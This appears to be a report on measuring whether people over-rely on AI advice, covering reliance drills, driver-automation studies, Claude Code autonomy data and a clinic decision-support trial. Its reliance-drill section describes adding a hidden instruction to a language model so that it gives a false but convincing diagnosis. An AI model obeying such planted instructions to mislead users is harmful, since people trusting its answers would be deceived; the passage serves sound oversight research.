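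On these figures, 75% of crew A's first answers were right (120 when the AI was also right and 30 when the AI was wrong). Its final answers were 84% right, which is better than both its first answers and the AI's 80%, and so meets Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance.

The study's participants didn't reach that standard. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half its advice was wrong. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct answer, participants kept their answer about 70% of the time, with or without explanations. Their accuracy after advice was 56.3% with explanations and 53.9% without, and neither was significantly better than their accuracy alone. An AI that is wrong half the time gives researchers many errors to study, but the results are a poor guide to how often people would follow an AI accurate enough to be worth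 buying.

Terms also vary between studies. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares labels for cases in which an operator starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's correct one. This switch is "appropriate reliance" in the traditional scheme, "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, and "beneficial over-reliance" in a third scheme, which measures how strongly the AI dominates the final decision. A commander who reads that crews showed over-reliance needs to know which scheme the testers used.

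Unlike the simple over-reliance and under-reliance rates, both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures require a first answer, given before the person sees the AI's advice. Free-play trials seldom record one, because crews don't normally announce a decision before they look at their equipment. Asking them to do so can also affect the result, since people may stick to an answer they have already given. Schoeffer and colleagues cite both problems as reasons for studying decisions in which people see the AI's advice from the start.

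For slow work, such as examining photographs, testers could hide the AI's output in a random tenth of cases until the analyst has entered an answer. A delayed alarm would be dangerous in flight, so helicopter testers would have to do this in a simulator. Testers can measure the average accuracy of crews without the AI by randomly assigning access to it, but they can't learn this way what a particular crew would have done about a particular alarm.

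### Reliance drills

Testers also need enough AI errors to measure over-reliance. If an AI is wrong once in 100 outputs, a crew that makes 200 decisions will see about two errors. If the crew follows one of them, its over-reliance rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 90%. Over-reliance is harder to measure with a more accurate AI, because crews see fewer errors.

One solution is a reliance drill, in which an investigator secretly makes an AI's output worse and watches whether people follow it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes these drills and compares them to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. For example, a doctor might alter an AI's diagnosis before medical students see it, then check whether they report the mistake. With a language model, the investigator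 can instead add a hidden instruction to give a false but convincing answer. Hunter and colleagues used such an instruction to make a model misdiagnose a hole in the heart as a narrowed valve.

A planted error should be detectable but not obvious. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that a person would solve better alone, so a drill should use problems that the person can solve. If a crew accepts an error that no crew could have spotted, that is evidence about the system rather than the crew. Testers can check whether the problems are solvable by giving them to similar crews without the AI. If testers can't decide in advance how bad an error must be, Hunter and colleagues suggest using a range of errors from small to glaring.

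Planting 20 errors in one crew's 200 decisions would distort the trial, because it would raise the AI's error rate from 1% to 11% and the crew would rightly start to trust it less. Planting one error for each of 20 crews would be better. If eight crews followed the error, the estimated over-reliance rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 61%. That range is wide, but it rules out over-reliance being either rare or universal.

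Drills also raise ethical problems, because they deceive the people taking part and could hurt others. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, but a drill in a training room is safest. Hunter and colleagues think the choice depends on how sure investigators are that they can stop the drill before it does serious harm. In a hospital, a manager could secretly schedule drills so that they don't coincide with emergencies, or let some doctors suspend them. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a dedicated training environment.

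Afterwards, investigators have to check whether anybody acted on the false advice and repair any damage. They should also debrief the people involved. Staff who constantly expect a trick may become anxious, reject good advice, or turn to AI systems that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues suggest starting with a simple warning for people who fail, and moving to a course only if the problem continues.

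Testers of the helicopter detector could keep it silent near a mock launcher to see whether the crew was still searching for threats without its help. Testers should never suppress a warning about a real hazard, such as a power line. Before the trial, crews should consent to the possibility that some outputs may be false, though they needn't know when. As with usage logs, commanders should promise not to punish honest mistakes.

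Even that general warning will make some crews more suspicious, and a crew that thinks the detector may be rigged will be less inclined to experiment with it. Testers should therefore leave both the warning and the drills until after the period for discovering new uses. They should also count how often crews reject correct outputs, because a crew that ignores everything the AI produces will pass every drill.

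## Whether reliance in a trial predicts reliance in service

A month of free play might show that helicopter crews follow a threat detector in 40% of the cases where it is wrong. Commanders would then want to know whether the figure will still be near 40% after the whole force has had the detector for a year. Supporters of free-play trials expect it to be, because crews who are free to leave the detector off in a trial weigh much the same reasons for and against using it as they will in service. Sceptics reply that a few volunteers in their first weeks with the detector, flying with observers aboard, are a poor sample of its eventual users.

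The closest evidence comes from studies of drivers, programmers and clinicians who could choose how much to rely on automation. None of these studies followed people from a trial into ordinary service, but they show how much reliance can change within a few weeks.

### A month with a partly automated car

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90. The car's Pilot Assist system controls the speed and steers to stay in lane, but the driver must still watch the road and hold the wheel. The researchers recorded when drivers took both hands off the wheel or handled a phone or screen. The lead author worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit. According to its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the drivers began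 the month about as attentive with Pilot Assist as without it, but by the end they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement when using it.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from these drivers (group A) and added two later groups. The 29 drivers covered about 8,620 miles on motorways and similar roads. The table shows the share of time they spent on tasks that took their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating.

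| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, first and second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

A two-week trial would have badly underestimated later distraction in groups A and B, but would have predicted it almost perfectly in group C, whose drivers spent about a third of their time on other tasks from the start.

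The figures for groups A and B come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes. One driver eating during a few commutes could account for much of the rise. Group A's increase on this measure was not statistically significant, but its drivers' share of time with both hands off the wheel rose significantly, from 0.5% to 6.2%.

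Drivers also switched the automation on less often in the second half of the month. A tester who counted only how often they used it would have concluded that reliance was falling, even though watching their eyes and hands would have suggested that it was rising.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) found a similar split with Tesla's Autopilot. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, they followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, including 12,161 miles on Autopilot. Autopilot shows a visual alert if the car's sensors detect no force on the steering wheel. If the driver doesn't respond, it adds sounds, then slows the car and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

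Between the first week and the fourth, alerts that stopped at the visual stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while alerts that escalated further fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the alert escalated. In the seconds around the visual alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and drivers let go again about a second sooner after an alert stopped.

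A one-week trial would therefore have underestimated the rate of visual alerts in week four by about 21% and overestimated the rate of escalated alerts nearly threefold. The alerts are also an imperfect measure of inattention. In about half of the visual alerts where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but wasn't turning it. The rate of visual alerts barely changed between weeks three and four, which may mean habits were settling, but Mueller and colleagues say they can't tell without a longer study.

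### More freedom and more interruptions

When Anthropic studied the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent asked permission before each action by default, but programmers could let it act without asking. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and people with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

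Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the change in approvals as "a steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that some users may have adjusted the default to suit themselves. People may also have stopped thinking much about the requests. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of requests and suggests that manual review can become habitual.

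Approval and interruption rates don't show whether supervision got better. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A user who checks every action and approves 97% will reject 30, which could include all 20 harmful actions or none. A user who approves everything in advance and interrupts 50 times could also catch all 20 or none. To tell over-reliance from good supervision, researchers would need to know which actions were harmful. They could plant errors or have experts examine a random sample of sessions.

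The rise in interruptions is mild evidence for better supervision, because users who never look at the agent's work have little reason to stop it. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more during complex tasks. If they also give the agent more of these tasks, they may interrupt more often without being any more watchful. Users also interrupt only after the agent has started work, which may be too late if it has already done something hard to undo, such as deleting a database.

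### Changed habits or different people

New and experienced users may also be different kinds of people. Anthropic's graph of approvals covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions before the study came out in February 2026, a user had to average about five a day. These users may have been more willing than most to let the agent run from their first week.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 new users are casual and always approve actions in advance in 15% of their sessions. The other 200 are enthusiasts and always do so in 40%. The average for new users is

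0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.20.

If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 40%. The graph rises from 20% to 40% even though no user has changed.

The Volvo drivers may have had the opposite problem. Some of them used Pilot Assist cautiously, decided against it and stopped. Reagan and colleagues think this probably exaggerated the increase in distraction, because these careful drivers counted towards the Pilot Assist figures only in the first half of the month. Mueller and colleagues gave each driver a separate baseline in their statistical model, so their results are better evidence of change within individuals.

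Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing the early and late sessions of each person who reached 750 sessions, and leaving out everyone else. This requires many sessions per person, which even a large dataset may lack. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions each.

The distinction matters to commanders because the remedies differ. If crews become careless with experience, they need refresher training. If instead careful crews stop using the detector while careless ones keep using it, commanders should find out why the careful crews stopped.

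### Clinic alerts that staff could ignore

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that checks their work as they enter it into a patient's record. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can then ignore it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly chosen about half the clinicians at each clinic to see the tool's alerts. For the rest, the tool ran in a "shadow mode" that logged what it would have shown. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

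To see whether clinicians were acting on the alerts, Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of at least one part of the record was still red. The share began at 35–40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who didn't, so seeing the alerts made little difference at first. Penda's managers then made the tool faster and refined its alerts. They also coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions and told each clinician how their share compared with everyone else's. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

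A trial that ended in the first weeks would have predicted that staff would mostly ignore the tool. But the later figure would be just as misleading for a hospital that installed the tool without coaching its staff. The managers made several changes at about the same time, so it isn't clear which one mattered most, and the study ended before anyone could see what would happen if the coaching stopped.

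Acting on more alerts was probably an improvement. Independent doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment was left in red, compared with 34% where it was left in green. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made about 4% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, which could be due to chance. In the main period, they made about 13% fewer.

But a rate of zero would not be ideal, because the doctors found no treatment error in about a third of the visits where the treatment was left in red. Clinicians also learned to avoid triggering red alerts. They may have done this by giving better care or by writing notes to satisfy the AI. The doctors judged only the written records, so they couldn't always have told the difference.

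### From trial crews to the whole force

If testers pick unusually keen or careful crews, the reliance they measure may not match that of crews in service. Even ordinary commuters in the same city, with the same model of car, varied widely in how much they used Pilot Assist. The three Volvo groups used it for about 7%, 10% and 35% of their recorded driving time. The group that used it most had been recruited under different rules, and its training had emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the earlier groups' training had emphasised its limits. An enthusiastic instructor could distort a military trial in the same way.

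A small trial may also miss the few people who cause most of the trouble. Four of the 14 Tesla drivers were locked out of Autopilot a total of 16 times, and one of them was locked out 12 times. If one driver in 14 is like that, a random group of 14 has a 35% chance of including none. The chance is higher if a squadron commander chooses dependable people for the trial.

Testers should draw crews at random from groups with different levels of experience, then report the results for each group separately. Suppose novices follow 30% of the detector's wrong outputs and experienced crews follow 10%. A trial with equal numbers of each gives an average of 20%, but if four-fifths of the crews in service are experienced, the better forecast is

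0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14.

A trial with little equipment can still include many people if they take turns using it. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, recruited 120 drivers for its *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* and lent each of them one of ten cars for four weeks.

### When people know that testers are watching

Many of the Volvo and Tesla drivers took their hands off the wheel even though cameras filmed them throughout, and they might have behaved worse without the cameras. Reagan and colleagues cite interviews in which some Tesla owners described defeating the car's sensors to avoid its alerts. Few people would do that in a borrowed car fitted with a research institute's cameras.

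The Penda study suggests that people respond more strongly when somebody tells them their scores. Managers in that study gave feedback to change behaviour, but testers who debrief crews after every flight may have the same effect unintentionally.

Testers can address this by recording reliance in a log that runs in the background for weeks before and after the visible part of the trial. Crews should know about the log and agree to it, but it shouldn't draw their attention. Testers can also measure how observers affect reliance by putting them aboard randomly chosen flights and logging every flight. If crews follow 20% of wrong outputs with an observer and 35% without one, the 35% figure is the better forecast of reliance in service. The log itself would still affect crews, though they will probably think about it less as the weeks pass.

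### When mistakes do no real harm

Crews in a trial may shoot more readily than they would in combat because their missiles are simulated. But they may also ignore alarms that they would obey if a real launcher could kill them, so testers can't adjust every estimate of reliance in the same direction.

The driving and clinic studies reveal little about this problem because lives were at stake throughout. The Tesla results do suggest that people adjust their reliance to the consequences they face for a mistake. Drivers increasingly avoided the warnings that could lead to a lockout but set off more visual alerts, which had no such penalty.

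Testers could raise the stakes on some randomly chosen missions, for example by sending a crew home as soon as it hits a civilian vehicle. If reliance hardly changes, they can be somewhat more confident that the trial predicts reliance in service. But no penalty on a test range affects crews as much as the fear of dying, so testers should repeat the measurements in the first months of service, when crews face real danger, and treat the trial's result as provisional until then.

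### Updates after the trial

Volvo dealers updated the study cars twice during routine maintenance, although the researchers hadn't asked them to. After the first update, the automatic steering cut out less often. The second made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. Each of the three groups therefore drove a different version, and the last group was also trained and recruited differently. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* quotes Reagan saying the team "couldn't say for sure" whether the software had caused the differences. The cars in the Tesla study used twelve versions of their software.

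An update can change reliance without changing the AI's advice. Penda's engineers found that the tool had become too slow in busy clinics and cut its average response time to under three seconds, so advice arrived while clinicians could still use it. Anthropic has since made Claude Code's auto mode, which lets it work for longer without asking, the default for several subscription plans. Users previously had to choose to let it continue, but those on these plans may now do so only because they never opened the settings.

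Testers should therefore retest after any update that changes the system's errors, alerts, speed or default settings. To compare the versions fairly, they can randomly assign some crews to the new one and keep the rest on the old one for a few weeks. The Volvo researchers couldn't do this because the groups drove one after another. If an update fixes a dangerous fault, every crew should get it at once, and testers will have to settle for comparing each crew's behaviour before and after.

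### Linking trial and service records

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to follow the same crews from a trial into service and measure reliance the same way throughout. For each decision, they would need to record a crew code, the software version, the system's advice, the crew's action and, where possible, the right answer. They would compare the trial with the first, third, sixth and twelfth months of service. They would also need records from crews that never took part in the trial, since taking part may change how a crew uses the system.

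The Pentagon's AI office has asked industry for ways to predict how users will behave and to monitor operational users' trust continuously, DefenseScoop reports. Trust ratings alone wouldn't be enough to show whether reliance in a trial predicts reliance in service.

A trial could predict how crews rank in their reliance on the system, their average reliance, or both. Suppose crews follow 20% of wrong outputs in the trial and 35% in service, but the crews that followed the most in the trial still follow the most a year later. Commanders could use the trial to decide which crews need more training, but they would underestimate the total harm. If the average stays at 20% and the ranking changes, they could use the trial to estimate harm but not to choose which crews to train.

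The researchers would need to see how each crew responds to many wrong outputs. Suppose crews' true over-reliance rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and no crew's rate changes between trial and service. If each crew meets only ten wrong outputs in each period, chance will reduce the expected correlation between the trial and service rates to about 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. With 100 wrong outputs in each period, it would be about 0.83. Researchers who didn't allow for this could easily mistake a lack of data for evidence that trials fail to predict service.
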